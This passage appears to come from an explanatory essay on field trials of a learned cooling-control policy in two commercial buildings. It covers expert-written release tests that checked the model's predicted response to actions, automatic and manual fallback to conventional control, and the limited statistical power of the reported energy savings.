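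#### A release test that experts wrote

Luo and colleagues retrained their models for the two commercial buildings every day and let the policy explore in 5% of its decisions, about 14 times a day. The policy explored only actions that satisfied the limits and looked promising.

The early models had small prediction errors, but their predictions depended little on the actions. The conventional controller had taken nearly the same actions throughout the recorded data, so a model could predict energy use well from weather and load alone. Such a model is useless for choosing actions, and the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this.

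The engineers therefore wrote tests based on what cooling experts knew. For example, running too many chillers when demand is low wastes energy. To test this relationship, they changed only the number of chillers in the model's input and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Some changes to the model improved this score but made the ordinary prediction error worse, and the engineers accepted them.

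OpenAI's experts had only an impression that conflicted with good measurements. Luo and colleagues turned their experts' knowledge into a measurement that could block a release. This approach works where experts can state what should happen, as they can for chillers, but it is harder to apply to the tone of a conversation. It also cannot detect faults the experts have not thought of.

Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to propose any action. It could fail to propose one when the limits contradicted each other, and the engineers found several such conflicts during the trial. Luo's team and Trane could also switch the policy off if they were uncomfortable with its choices, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. This made stopping easier than resuming, which suits a system where a few hours under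 the old controller wastes only some energy.

During the trials, the policy broke the limits on measurements about as often as the conventional controller. The two controllers alternated daily for about three months, so the reported savings are based on at most about 45 days of each per building. If daily energy use varied by 10% after adjustment for weather and load, that much data would be enough to detect a difference of about 6%, but not a small rise in a rare fault. According to the survey, these were two field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout.
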